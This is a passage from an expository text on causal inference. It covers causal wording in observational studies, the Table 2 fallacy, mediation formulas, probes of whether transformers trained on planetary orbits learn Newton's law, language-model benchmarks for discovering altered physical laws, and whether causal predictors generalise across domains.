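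Reviewers read a third of the articles in full. Four in five of these articles discussed how the exposure might affect the outcome, and about a third adjusted for ten or more variables, but only 3.8% presented a formal causal model. A quarter carried a disclaimer about causation.

The ratings are rough. Even after training, the two independent reviewers gave the linking sentence the same rating in only 35% of cases. Many of the reviewers probably joined the project because causal language interested them. Haber and colleagues treat the disagreement as a finding in itself. When the reviewers rated words separately, they came close to a consensus only on "cause". More than half thought "associate" has at least some causal implication.

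Readers without such training draw causal conclusions too. Gershman and Ullman (2023), in *Causal implicatures from correlational statements*, gave American adults statements about invented things, such as "Themaglin is associated with an increased risk of Pneuben". When asked which was more likely to cause the other, 84% to 87% chose the first thing named. With the plain statement "X is associated with Y", most people in one experiment thought Y caused X, but those in the next showed no clear preference.

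These questions forced people to choose a direction, so a third experiment let them answer that another factor explained both. Most people still inferred that X causes Y from "X is associated with an increased risk of Y". For the plain statement, 47% chose one of the two causal directions. Gershman and Ullman acknowledge that some people may have understood the longer phrase as "taking X is associated with an increased risk of Y", which already describes an action. Because the names were invented, people could also rely only on the wording, whereas few would conclude from "a low barometer reading is associated with an increased risk of storms" that the barometer causes storms.

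### Should journals restrict the word "cause"?

Some journals forbid causal language in studies other than randomised trials. Haber and colleagues say that people often justify this rule with the mistaken belief that only trials can support causal conclusions. A better argument for the rule is that adjustment can leave large errors that nobody would notice without a trial, as the advertising experiments in the last section showed. Journalists will also repeat an author's claim that a food "reduces" deaths, and exaggerated reports often start with the study's own wording. An editor can also check an author's verbs much more easily than the assumption that no confounder is missing.

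The epidemiologist Miguel Hernán argued in 2018 that avoiding the word "causal" hides the question a study is meant to answer. Suppose researchers report that people who drink a glass of wine a day have fewer heart attacks, after adjusting for age, income and smoking. If they only want to know how often wine and heart attacks occur together, there is no confounding to remove. The adjustment makes sense as a way to find out whether wine affects the risk of heart attacks. Once the researchers state that aim, critics can ask whether they adjusted for the right variables. If they claim only an association, they can dismiss that criticism and still let readers conclude that wine lowers the risk.

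The evidence supports Hernán on the main point. "Associate" was also the most common linking word in the 105 randomised trials that Haber and colleagues examined for comparison, so readers can't tell from the word which kind of study they are reading. The word doesn't stop them from drawing causal conclusions either. But wording has some influence, since about half the people in the third experiment drew no causal conclusion from a plain statement of association.

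The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because a paper can ask a causal question and answer it cautiously. Hernán wanted authors to state that their goal is to estimate a causal effect, not to claim that they have proved one. The wine paper could read: "We wanted to estimate the effect of wine on heart attacks. Our estimate is correct only if drinkers and non-drinkers of the same age, income and smoking habits would otherwise have had the same risk." A ban on causal words would exclude the first sentence, which readers need in order to see why the second matters.

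### The Table 2 fallacy

The first table in a medical paper usually describes the participants, and the second often lists the coefficients of an adjusted regression. In *The Table 2 Fallacy*, Westreich and Greenland (2013) named the mistake of interpreting all these coefficients in the same way. They cite a study of violence at work and the use of psychiatric drugs. Its second table listed the estimate for violence alongside those for gender, age, education, income and living with a partner.

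The job-training example shows what goes wrong. If someone has measured motivation, the regression of income on attendance (X) and motivation (Z) is

Y = X + 2Z + V.

The coefficient of X is the whole effect of an hour's training, but the coefficient of Z is only part of the effect of motivation, because motivated people also attend more training. A unit of motivation adds 2 to income directly and 1 through an extra hour of training, or 3 in total. Both coefficients are correct, but anyone who compares them as if both were total effects will underestimate the effect of motivation.

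A hidden confounder can make the coefficient of Z differ even from the direct effect of Z. Suppose a supportive family makes people more motivated and also helps them find better jobs. Each unit of support adds 1 to income, and support is half a unit higher, on average, for each unit of motivation. The coefficient of X remains 1, because families affect attendance only through motivation, and the regression adjusts for motivation. The coefficient of Z rises to 2.5, although the direct effect of motivation is still 2.

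Westreich and Greenland's example estimates the effect of HIV infection on the risk of stroke, adjusting for smoking and age. In their diagram, age affects smoking, and both affect the risk of HIV infection and of stroke. If a hidden factor such as stress also makes people more likely to smoke and to have strokes, the estimate for HIV is still valid, but those for smoking and age are not. Adjusting for smoking, a common effect of age and stress, creates an association between them, so the coefficient for age includes some of the effect of stress.

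The same problem affects claims that an exposure is more harmful to some people than to others. HIV might raise the risk of stroke more among smokers than among non-smokers only because more smokers are under stress. The difference would be real, but giving up smoking would not remove it.

Teaching may contribute to the mistake. *Understanding regression models and regression coefficients* (2013), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, quotes a correspondent who objects to textbooks that explain each coefficient as the effect of one variable with the others "held constant". The phrase suggests an experiment, but the regression only compares people who happen to have the same values of the other variables. Stock and Watson's textbook does warn students not to interpret the coefficients of control variables causally, but Bandoli, Palmsten and colleagues (2018) found in *Revisiting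 the Table 2 Fallacy* that researchers still commonly report several adjusted effects from one model.

Authors who want the total effect of every variable need a separate regression for each, with its own set of adjustments. The extra regressions also increase the chance of a false positive, so leaving the other coefficients out of the main table is often better.

### Two mediation formulas that always agree

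Mediation analysis estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable, the mediator. In Bollen and Pearl's example, men and women have different chances of being hired. Some of the gap may come directly from employers' decisions and some from differences in qualifications. The direct part would disappear if employers didn't know applicants' gender, and the indirect part would disappear if qualifications were equal.

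Researchers commonly estimate the indirect part with three regressions. With all variables measured as distances from their averages, let X be the exposure, M the proposed mediator and Y the outcome:

- Y = cX + error
- M = aX + e₁
- Y = c′X + bM + e₂

One formula for the indirect effect is the difference c − c′, the amount by which the coefficient of X falls when M enters the regression. The other is the product ab, the slope from X to M multiplied by the slope from M to Y. A researcher who gets 1 from both might think the agreement confirms that M mediates the effect.

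However, the two formulas always agree. Substituting the second equation into the third gives

Y = (c′ + ab)X + (be₁ + e₂).

Least squares makes both e₁ and e₂ uncorrelated with X, so the last bracket is uncorrelated with X too. This equation is therefore the regression of Y on X, which means that c = c′ + ab, and c − c′ = ab. The proof doesn't use any assumption about what causes what. In the job-training example, the formulas agree for the true causal order and for two false ones:

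| Assumed order | c | c′ | c − c′ | ab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation → attendance → income (true) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| Attendance → motivation → income | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 × 2 = 1 |
| Attendance → income → motivation | 1/2 | −1/6 | 2/3 | 2 × 1/3 = 2/3 |

Based on the second line, a researcher would report that training raises income by 2 and that half of this comes from greater motivation. In fact, training raises income by 1 and has no effect on motivation, which is a confounder here.

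The identity is exact when a researcher fits all three regressions to the same cases by least squares. With logistic regression, which predicts the odds of an outcome such as a stroke, the two formulas can give different results, but the researcher can't infer the direction of the arrows from that difference either.

An experiment in which the town assigned the hours of training at random would expose the mistake. Attendance would be unrelated to motivation, so a would be zero and both formulas would give an indirect effect of zero. But randomising the exposure is not enough when a is not zero, because a hidden common cause of the mediator and the outcome can still distort b. Bollen also points out, in a textbook quoted by Denis and Legerski, that the division into direct and indirect effects depends on which variables are in the model.

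### Signs to look for in a paper

- **Regression mistaken for a structural equation.** The authors define the error as the difference between y and its conditional expectation, and later "assume" that it is uncorrelated with x. Or they define a coefficient by E(Y|X) and use it to predict the result of a policy.
- **An equation that holds by accounting.** One side is the sum or difference of the terms on the other, as with stored energy. Look for a separate account of how the other terms respond when someone changes one of them.
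- **A causal claim in associational language.** The abstract says "associated with", but the paper ends by advising people to do something. Ask whether the advice would still make sense if a common cause explained the whole association. A long list of adjustments with no stated causal question is another sign.
- **The Table 2 fallacy.** The discussion compares the coefficients of the exposure and the control variables, or calls them all "independent effects". Check whether a control variable affects the outcome partly through the exposure, and whether the authors looked for confounders of that variable as well.
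- **Mediation inferred from arithmetic.** The evidence is that a coefficient shrank when the mediator entered the regression, or that two formulas gave the same answer. Look for reasons to believe that the exposure changes the mediator, and for adjustment for common causes of the mediator and the outcome.

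## Testing whether a trained model has learned a mechanism

A trained neural network is a formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training sets so that the outputs match the data. Unlike most equations in papers, it comes with no explanation in words. Nobody can tell by reading the parameters whether the network has learned a mechanism or only which values tend to occur together. Researchers have tested this on planetary orbits, which two very different methods can predict equally well.

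### Two ways to continue an orbit

Suppose a planet circles a star at the Earth's distance and speed, and someone records its position once a week, measured from the star. The positions obey

next position = 1.9855 × present position − previous position.

We can calculate the number 1.9855 in two ways. The first uses only past positions, which show that the planet advances by 6.9° a week, and 2 cos 6.9° is 1.9855. The second uses Newton's law. Gravity bends the path by an amount that depends on the star's mass M and the distance r, so the number is 2 − GMt²/r³, where t is one week. This also comes to 1.9855.

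If the star's mass suddenly doubled, the second method would change the number to 1.9710 at once. The first would keep using 1.9855 until new positions showed that the orbit had changed. As long as nothing disturbs the orbit, you can't tell from the predictions which method produced them.

### A transformer trained on orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. The simulation left out the forces between planets. Each training sequence listed the positions of a star and up to ten planets, either every week or every six months. The researchers divided each coordinate's range, −50 to 50 AU, into 7,000 bins. They treated each bin as a token, like a word in a text, and trained the network to predict the next token from the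 earlier ones.

The network predicted the positions of planets in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999. R² is the share of the variation that predictions account for, so 1 would be perfect. Vafa and colleagues then asked whether the network had also learned a world model, a representation of the system's state and the rules it follows. In Newton's mechanics, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which together determine where each planet goes next.

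### The inductive bias probe

Many formulas fit any limited set of data, so a network's answers in new cases depend on which formulas its training tends to favour. This tendency is called its inductive bias. The inductive bias probe of Vafa and colleagues measures this bias by giving the network small new tasks and examining how it generalises from them to new cases.

One of their simpler examples is a walker on a line with five positions. The walker starts at position 1 and at each step moves right (R), moves left (L) or stays. A network learns to predict the next move from the list of moves so far. The lists RR and RRRL both end at position 3, so a network that keeps track of the position should treat them alike. The probe checks this as follows:

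1. Give each of the five positions a label, 0 or 1, at random.
2. Take a copy of the network and fine-tune it, which means training it a little further, on 100 lists of moves with the label of the position where each list ends.
3. Let the copy label lists that were not among the 100.
4. Repeat this with 100 sets of random labels, and compare the answers for pairs of lists.

RR and RRRL end at the same position, so they should receive the same label every time. RR and R end at different positions, so their labels should differ about half the time. Same-position and different-position pairs are scored separately, with 1 for perfect performance and 0 for answers that carry no information. The transformer scored 0.48 on same-position pairs and 0.68 on different-position pairs, although the move it rated most likely was always legal. An older type of network, the LSTM, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

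A network can predict legal moves without keeping track of the position, because all three moves are legal at positions 2, 3 and 4. Networks trained on the board game Othello showed signs of such a shortcut. They were more likely to treat two different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both.

For the orbits, each of the 100 tasks was to predict a different weighted sum of the quantities in Newton's state. The researchers compared the transformer with an "oracle", a simple model that received the true state as input. If the transformer also relied on the state, it should give similar answers for two states whenever the oracle does. Instead, it often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

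A planet's mass hardly affects its path, so no network could work out the mass from such data, and this comparison might seem unfair. But a transformer still did poorly when Vafa and colleagues trained it on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, where the motion of both reveals both masses, and gave it two labelled points from every orbit in the test.

A network can score low on the probe and still have learned something useful. A transformer trained on Othello games scored no higher than an untrained one. But when the researchers fine-tuned both to tell which colour had more pieces on the board, the trained one was right 96% of the time and the untrained one 75%.

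### Extracting a force law

A more direct test is to fine-tune the transformer to predict gravitational forces. Vafa and colleagues gave it the true force at 1% of the positions in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in about 10,000 simulated systems and applied symbolic regression to its predictions. Symbolic regression searches through formulas built from a chosen set of operations for one that is both short and accurate. Here the operations included multiplication and taking a reciprocal, which are enough to write Newton's law.

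The search never found Newton's law. For five samples of 1,000 predictions each, it returned five different formulas, among them

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁).

None of the five contains both masses and the distance, and three leave out the distance altogether.

The researchers ran the same search on a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities and predicted each force from the two most similar states in its training data. The search recovered Newton's law from this model's predictions in all five samples, so neither the search nor a lack of examples explains the transformer's failure. But this model had an easier task, because the transformer had to infer the state from a list of positions.

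Vafa and colleagues go further than their evidence when they conclude that the transformer behaves as if it had constructed a different law for each sample. All five samples came from one fine-tuned network and one set of test orbits, and a single network can't follow five laws for the same quantity. More likely, no short formula describes its predictions well, so the search fitted the peculiarities of each sample. The main result, that the predictions don't follow Newton's law, doesn't depend on this interpretation.

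In an appendix, they report a smaller experiment with three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received five simulated orbits of 450 positions, with the strength of the force at ten positions per orbit, and had to fill in the rest. The instructions did not reveal that the numbers were forces. In the example they print, the number is 2.908 × 10⁻⁵ at a distance of 26.99 AU from the sun. Someone who guessed that it follows an inverse-square law could calculate the value for the last position, at 25.62 AU:

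2.908 × 10⁻⁵ × (26.99/25.62)² = 3.23 × 10⁻⁵.

Most of the models' answers were poor, and symbolic regression did not recover Newton's law from them either. Language models of that time could state the law when asked, but in this test they had to recognize that it applied.

### Ellipses or forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace part of the transformer's failure to the way Vafa and colleagues divided the coordinates into bins, each with its own token. The network represents each token by a list of 768 numbers, which are random before training. At first, the lists for two neighbouring bins, about 2 million km apart, are no more alike than the lists for two bins on opposite sides of the solar system. The network has to learn from the data which bins are close together.

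The network learned the tokens' coordinates only roughly. Liu and colleagues tried to reproduce each token's coordinate with a weighted sum of its 768 numbers, and the best sum had an R² of 0.86. When they used these sums to redraw a circle, it came out as four blurred clouds. A network with such a distorted map can hardly calculate a force that depends on distance. Using fewer bins improves the map but makes the positions coarser. In small experiments with waves in one dimension, a map with twice as many bins needed about 2.2 times as much data to be equally good.

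The alternative is to use the coordinates themselves as inputs and outputs. The network predicted long paths by treating its own predictions as past positions, so small errors grew until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. To fix this, Liu and colleagues added random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to correct errors. With suitable noise, it predicted orbits better than the token-based versions at every amount of training data they tried.

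Even then, the network represented forces accurately only if it received very few past positions. The table shows how well a weighted sum of its internal values reproduced the force and the shape of the ellipse:

| Past positions the network receives | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse | Error in predicted positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 | larger |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 | smaller |

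The network with 100 positions appears to fit an ellipse to the past path and continue it. An ellipse describes which positions occur together on one orbit, but not how the planet would move if someone changed the star's mass or pushed the planet. The network still predicts undisturbed orbits better, because an error in one position matters less when it can use a hundred positions. Someone who picked the more accurate network would therefore get the one that represents the force less well.

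The experiment's causal reading is limited because every simulated star had the same mass, so the force depended only on the planet's position. If the stars' masses had varied, as they did in the simulations by Vafa and colleagues (0.5 to 5 solar masses), two past positions would not have been enough to determine the force. Two positions give the planet's velocity, but a third is needed to calculate how fast the velocity is changing, and hence the star's mass. The two-position network may therefore have learned the force around one particular star rather than Newton's law.

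Liu argues in the February 2026 blog post *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?* that a network doesn't need Newton's laws to have a valid world model. People can predict where a ball will land without knowing any equations. If the only task is to predict orbits, several world models may do equally well, and more varied tasks would distinguish them. For example, fitting ellipses fails for chaotic motion, where Newton's laws still apply.

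### What a linear probe can show

The R² values in the table come from linear probes, which are regressions that predict a quantity from a network's activations, the values the network calculates between input and output. A high R² on new cases shows that the activations contain the quantity in a form that is easy to read out.

The probe shows that the activations are associated with the force, but not that the network uses the force to make its prediction. The activations could vary with the force without affecting the prediction, as the barometer's needle varies with the weather without affecting it. An intervention can test this. If the network uses the force, changing the activations so that the probe gives a larger force should make the predicted path bend more. Kenneth Li and colleagues did something similar in 2023 with a network trained on Othello, using a more complex probe. They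 altered the activations that encoded a piece on the board, and the network's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

A low R² from a linear probe doesn't prove that the quantity is absent either. A network might store a planet's distance and direction instead of its x and y coordinates. Distance and direction together determine x, but no weighted sum of them gives it. In a network trained on Othello, a linear probe is much better at distinguishing the current player's pieces from the opponent's than at distinguishing black pieces from white ones.

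Values like 0.9 are especially hard to interpret because planets on small orbits feel stronger forces, so a network that encodes only the size of the orbit carries some information about the force. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the method is also limited because researchers have to know what to look for. They could probe for force only because Newton had already introduced it.

### Newton's law from the real solar system

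In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) recovered Newton's law of gravitation with a neural network. They used 30 years of positions, at half-hour intervals, for 31 bodies: the Sun, the planets and the larger moons. The data came from NASA's Horizons system, which calculates positions by fitting the known laws of gravity to observations, so they are cleaner than telescope readings would be.

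The researchers built much of Newton's mechanics into the network:

- For each pair of bodies, the network calculates a force from their positions.
- The forces on the two bodies are equal and opposite (Newton's third law).
- The network adds up the forces on each body and divides the sum by an adjustable number for that body, which plays the role of its mass (the second law).
- The result is the body's acceleration, and training adjusts the network until this matches the data.

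Lemos and colleagues also encouraged the network to give the same results when the whole system is rotated. The network still had to learn the masses and how the force depends on distance. After training, they applied symbolic regression to the part of the network that calculates forces. Among more than a hundred million candidate formulas, Newton's law of gravitation had the best balance of accuracy and simplicity.

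The formula also predicted the orbits better than the network it came from. The network's predictions drifted from the true paths after several months. When the researchers replaced the network with the formula and estimated the masses again, the average error in the masses fell from 9.1% to 1.6%, and the predictions became about as good as those of Newton's law with the correct masses.

The mass estimates were worst for bodies that hardly affect any others, such as Mercury, Venus and some small moons. A body's own mass cancels when the network divides the force on it by that mass, so its mass can be inferred only from its pull on other bodies. Mercury and Venus have no moons that would show this pull. A larger network would not solve this identification problem.

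This success doesn't contradict the result of Vafa and colleagues. Lemos and colleagues assumed which quantities act on which and inferred the rest from the data. Observations gave a causal formula only when combined with causal assumptions, as one would expect from the causal hierarchy theorem. Liu and colleagues needed weaker assumptions, but their network produced no formula, and they checked it only for quantities they already knew.

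### Sentences that state mechanisms

A language model learns the probability of the next token given the text before it. In that respect it is an associative model, but it associates words, and many sentences describe mechanisms. If its training data includes textbooks, the data will contain statements that smoking causes cancer and that moving a barometer's needle doesn't cause storms, so the model can answer a causal question correctly by giving the most probable continuation.

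Matej Zečević and colleagues argued in *Causal Parrots* (2023) that when language models answer causal questions correctly, they are only repeating causal knowledge found in text and have no causal model of their own. For example, physical measurements show that temperatures are lower at higher altitudes, while a text may state that altitude affects temperature. That statement is a fact about a causal model, and a language model can learn which such facts go together in the same way it learns other patterns in text. The researchers tested models such as GPT-3 and concluded that they were weak even at repeating causal knowledge.

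Emre Kıcıman and colleagues took a more favourable view. They reported in 2023 that GPT-4 found the causal direction in 97% of the Tübingen cause-effect pairs, far more than methods that infer direction from noise. It used only the names of the variables, not the data. They also found that the models had memorised part of this collection. Still, correct knowledge from any source can help a researcher make a first draft of a causal diagram.

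Andrew Lampinen and colleagues gave a deeper reply, also in 2023. They showed that a system trained only to imitate recorded experiments can learn a strategy for experimenting, then use it to discover causal links that were not in its training data. Text contains many descriptions of experiments, so a language model could learn such strategies from it. The causal hierarchy theorem doesn't rule this out, because a description of an experiment contains information about interventions.

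In 2023, Zhijing Jin and colleagues gave language models lists of correlations between abstract variables and asked which causal claims followed. The models did little better than chance. Fine-tuning helped, but much of the improvement disappeared when the researchers renamed the variables or rephrased the questions.

The parrot argument plausibly explained how those models answered questions about familiar subjects. It is weaker as a claim about every language model, because it relies on how models are trained, and training a model to predict text doesn't determine what it can do with an experiment. A better test of whether a model has learned a mechanism uses a system that no text describes.

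### Discovering laws in altered worlds

Researchers create such systems by changing the laws of physics in a simulation. *NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) contains 324 tasks based on altered versions of known laws in 12 areas of physics. In a task on gravitation, the force might fall off as 1/r^1.5 instead of 1/r². A language model chooses the masses and the distance, the simulator returns a measurement, and after several rounds the model submits a formula. Because the model sets the inputs, no confounder can link them to the result.

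In the first version of the benchmark, GPT-5 found the right form of the law in 72.9% of tasks, and in 29.9% of the hardest ones, which hide a complicated law inside a larger system. The score ignores the values of constants. Measurement noise at a level of only 0.0001 lowered the accuracy of the smaller GPT-5-mini by 13 to 15%. More noise lowered it further, although the submitted formulas fitted the data about as well as before. The ability to run code slightly lowered the scores of the strongest models. Zheng and colleagues suggest that these models used code to refine a formula that already fitted fairly well, and stopped looking for a better one.

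*NewtonBench* gives the model the quantities that matter, but in *DiscoverPhysics* by Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026), the model has to find them itself. It places particles in one of 22 simulated worlds, observes how they move, and submits a program that predicts the motion and an explanation in words. Some worlds contain invisible particles or an extra dimension. The model passes if its program has an error below 10% and another language model, using criteria written by experts, scores its explanation at least 0.9 out of 1.

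GPT-5.5 predicted the motion most accurately, but Claude Opus 4.7 passed in more worlds. Wiemann and colleagues think GPT-5.5 tended to settle on a law early and then adjust that law's parameters. Both models did better when they chose their own experiments than when the particles started at random places. Neither reliably found hidden particles or extra dimensions, mainly because they had not experimented enough.

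*SciGame* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, the newest flagship model with published results of this kind, and eight other models on pairs of original and altered laws. Some laws were classics, and others came from papers published between April and September 2026, after the models' training data ended. Given four fixed observations, the models found the exact formula for an average of 58.6% of the original classics and none of the altered ones. For the recent laws, they found it for 21.3% of the originals and 8.9% of the altered versions.

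Zhao and colleagues conclude that familiar laws get in the way when the true law is different. But with only four observations, the original laws are easier even if familiarity does no harm in the altered worlds. A formula of the form F = k m₁^a m₂^b r^c has four unknown numbers. Four suitable observations can determine them, but can't also show that the formula has this form. A model that recognises a classic law doesn't need to find its form from the data.

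When GPT-6 Astra could choose its own experiments and decide when to stop, it found 16.7% of the altered recent laws, up from 9.7% with fixed observations. For the altered classic laws, the best score was 1.7%, or one run in 60. This gap is better evidence that familiar laws can mislead a model, though the two collections may differ in difficulty.

Part of the problem is how models handle evidence. In *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined 243 attempts by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at *NewtonBench* tasks. In 25.1% of them, the model made claims that its own data didn't support, and in 15.7% it kept a hypothesis after identifying evidence against it. The researchers then added EpiCompass, a procedure that makes the model record each hypothesis with the evidence for and against it, compare several candidates and check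 its answer before submitting it. The two error rates fell to 19.8% and 9.5%, and the share of laws found rose from 46.6% to 60.9%. Two other small or inexpensive models also improved with EpiCompass.

| Benchmark and date of results | Model | Laws found or worlds passed |
|---|---|---|
| *NewtonBench*, October 2025 | GPT-5 | 72.9% of all tasks, 29.9% of the hardest |
| *NewtonBench*, November 2026 | Muse-Glimmer-30B with EpiCompass | 72.1% of all tasks, 16.7% of the hardest |
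| *NewtonBench*, November 2026 | Gemini 3.7 Flash with EpiCompass | 53.0% of all tasks, 17.6% of the hardest |
| *DiscoverPhysics*, May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26.4% in one attempt, 50% in five |
| *DiscoverPhysics*, May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 21.7% in one attempt, 36.4% in five |
| *SciGame*, October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, choosing its experiments | 16.7% of altered recent laws |

The percentages measure different things, so they can be compared only within the same benchmark, and even then the set-ups may differ. The November results for *NewtonBench* also don't show what that month's strongest models could do.

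These results count against the claim that language models can only repeat causal statements. A model can't have read the law of a world that researchers invented for the test, so when it finds the law, it must have used the experiments. But a model may use experiments to find the law in one world and fall back on a familiar law in the next, so a high average score doesn't guarantee that its answer about a particular new system is based on evidence.

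### Tests in the order to apply them

To find out whether a trained model has learned a mechanism, one can start with tests that need only the data and the model's predictions, and leave tests that need access to its internal values until later.

1. **Check whether the data could reveal the mechanism.** If every star in the training data has the same mass, no network can learn from them how orbits depend on mass. *LLM-IDEA* (2026) proposes a way to study this directly, by keeping one law fixed and switching between observations that can identify it and observations that can't.
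2. **Test predictions on new cases of the same kind.** A model that fails here has not learned the mechanism well enough to use it. A model that passes may still have learned only a pattern such as the ellipse.
3. **Test predictions after an intervention.** Choose a change for which the possible formulas disagree. For the orbits, one could double the star's mass halfway through a sequence, supply three positions from the new orbit and let the network continue. Newton's law needs only those three, while a method that fits one ellipse to the whole sequence will go wrong. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) similarly scores models by their forecasts for interventions they have not yet seen.
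4. **Fine-tune the model on a related quantity.** Use few examples, and compare the result with an untrained network and with a model that receives the true state. If the model with the true state fails too, the task is too hard or has too few examples.
5. **Look for the mechanism's quantities inside the network.** If a probe finds the force, change the activations that encode it and see whether the predicted path changes as Newton's law requires.
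6. **Extract a formula and test it separately.** Repeat the search on several samples, since a different formula each time means that none of them describes the network well. If the same formula keeps coming back, try it on masses and distances outside the training data, because a formula fitted to a network's outputs can also reproduce the network's mistakes.

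## Whether causal models predict better when conditions change

A model trained on one hospital's patients often predicts less accurately at another hospital. Machine learning researchers call each setting a domain. Many have hoped that causal models would lose less accuracy in a new domain, because a mechanism can stay the same when other parts of the system change.

### Independent mechanisms

Schölkopf bases this hope on the principle of independent causal mechanisms, which treats the process behind the data as a set of modules "that do not inform or influence each other". The principle requires the autonomy that Haavelmo described, and also that knowing one mechanism gives no information about the others. Schölkopf also hypothesizes that a small change in conditions usually affects only a few mechanisms. If so, a model with a separate part for each mechanism would need only a few parts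 updated.

His example is the altitude and average temperature of weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. Suppose, with invented numbers, that temperature in both countries falls by 6°C per kilometre of altitude, with independent noise of variance 1 added. The stations' altitudes have a standard deviation of 0.5 km in the first country and 0.2 km in the second. Regressing temperature on altitude gives a slope of −6 in both. Regressing altitude on temperature gives a fall of 150 metres per degree in the first country and 98 in the second, so only the formula that predicts temperature, the effect, from altitude, the cause, works in both countries.

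The principle is an assumption and can fail. In Lucas's tax credit example, firms change how they invest when the government changes how it sets the credit.

### A cause and an effect as predictors

According to *Alleviating Privacy Attacks via Causal Learning* (2019), the relationship between an outcome and its causes stays the same under every intervention on the features (the variables used for prediction), while the outcome's relationship with other features may change.

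Suppose X is a person's exposure to some cause of a disease, Y is the severity of the disease and W is the result of a laboratory test. X has variance 1, and

Y = X + noise of variance 1

W = Y + noise of variance 0.1.

The best prediction of Y from X is X itself, with a mean squared error of 1. The best prediction from W is 0.952W, because cov(W,Y) is 2 and var(W) is 2.1. Its error is 2 − 2²/2.1, or 0.095. Predicting the disease from its effect therefore gives about a tenth of the error of predicting it from its cause.

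If a second hospital's test uses a reversed scale, so that W = −Y + noise, the old formula's error becomes 1.952Y − 0.952 × noise. Its average squared error is then 1.952² × 2 + 0.952² × 0.1, or about 7.7. The average squared error of the prediction from X is still 1.

A reversal is an extreme change, so the next table shows the results of a milder one, where the test responds more weakly to the disease. The last column uses the best formula at the first hospital that uses both features, (X + 10W)/11.

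| Change in W per unit of Y at the new hospital | Error using X | Error using W | Error using both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 1 | 0.095 | 0.091 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| 0 | 1 | 2.09 | 1.91 |
| −1 | 1 | 7.71 | 7.03 |

The formula with both features remains better than X alone until the response has fallen by more than two thirds. The error of X alone stays at 1 however the test changes, whereas the error of a formula that uses W has no upper limit. A predictor built on causes thus limits the worst-case error but has a larger error when changes are mild.

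Even this guarantee depends on the mechanism of Y staying the same. If exposure protected people at the second hospital, so that Y = −X + noise, the error using X would rise to 5, while the error using W would stay at 0.095.

### Searching for what stays the same

Often nobody knows which features are causes. In 2016 Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen proposed finding them by looking for relationships that stay the same. Their method, invariant causal prediction, works as follows:

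1. Collect data from several environments, such as hospitals.
2. For every possible set of features, test whether the distribution of Y given those features is the same in all environments.
3. Keep only the features that belong to every set that passes.

If the mechanism of Y is the same everywhere and there are no hidden confounders, every feature the method keeps is a cause of Y, except with a small probability that the researcher chooses. But the method may miss causes. Suppose two hospitals differ only in their laboratory test. The set {X} passes and every set containing W fails, but the empty set also passes, because Y has the same distribution in both hospitals. The method keeps only features that belong to every passing set, so it returns nothing. It would find X if exposure also varied more at one hospital than at the other.

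Testing every set of features is also slow, since 30 features have more than a billion subsets, and it makes little sense for images, where single pixels are not causes. In 2019 Martin Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which learns new features from the original ones. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) describes IRM as minimising the total error on condition that one final predictor is the best choice for the learned features in every training environment. A common test is ColoredMNIST, a set of coloured handwritten digits. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) describes a version in which colour correlates with the label in the training domains and the correlation reverses in the test domain.

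IRM's condition can admit the wrong features. Suppose W changes by 1 per unit of Y at one training hospital and by 0.8 at another. The best multiple of W is then 0.95 at the first and 1.16 at the second, so W alone fails the condition. X passes, but so does the combination 1.03W − 0.86X, because multiplying it by any number other than 1 would worsen its predictions at both hospitals. The combination's errors are 0.79 and 1.21, which average 1, the same as for X. IRM therefore ranks the two equally, although the combination's error would be 12.6 at a hospital with a reversed scale. A third training hospital where W responded differently to Y would rule out the combination.

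Elan Rosenfeld and colleagues identified major failures of invariant risk minimisation (IRM) in 2021. Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz had already compared methods designed to predict well in new domains, using image collections. They found that none consistently beat ordinary training, which pools all the data and minimises the average error. On one collection of artworks, clip art, product pictures and photographs, *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (2024) lists an average accuracy of 58.0% for IRM and 60.6% for ordinary training. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) found that the specialised methods clearly helped only when a misleading correlation was extreme, and that they still performed poorly in those cases.

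### Sixteen tasks with real data

These comparisons concern particular algorithms. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested the more basic claim that causes make better features. They trained models in some domains and tested them in others, using 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics.

They sorted the features using published research and expert advice. In the diabetes task, they counted education, sex, marital status and former smoking as causes. A wider set of "arguably causal" features also included obesity and diet, which affect diabetes but may also change after a diagnosis. They classed high blood pressure and heart disease as effects, or "anti-causal" features.

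In all 16 tasks, models with every feature were at least as accurate as models with only causal features, within the margin of error, in both the training domains and the new ones. The causal models also didn't generally lose less accuracy in the new domains. In each of the five tasks that had features classed as effects, adding these to the causes improved accuracy in the new domain. IRM and similar methods did no better than ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features. Nastl and Hardt tried invariant causal prediction on six tasks, and it returned any causes in only one.

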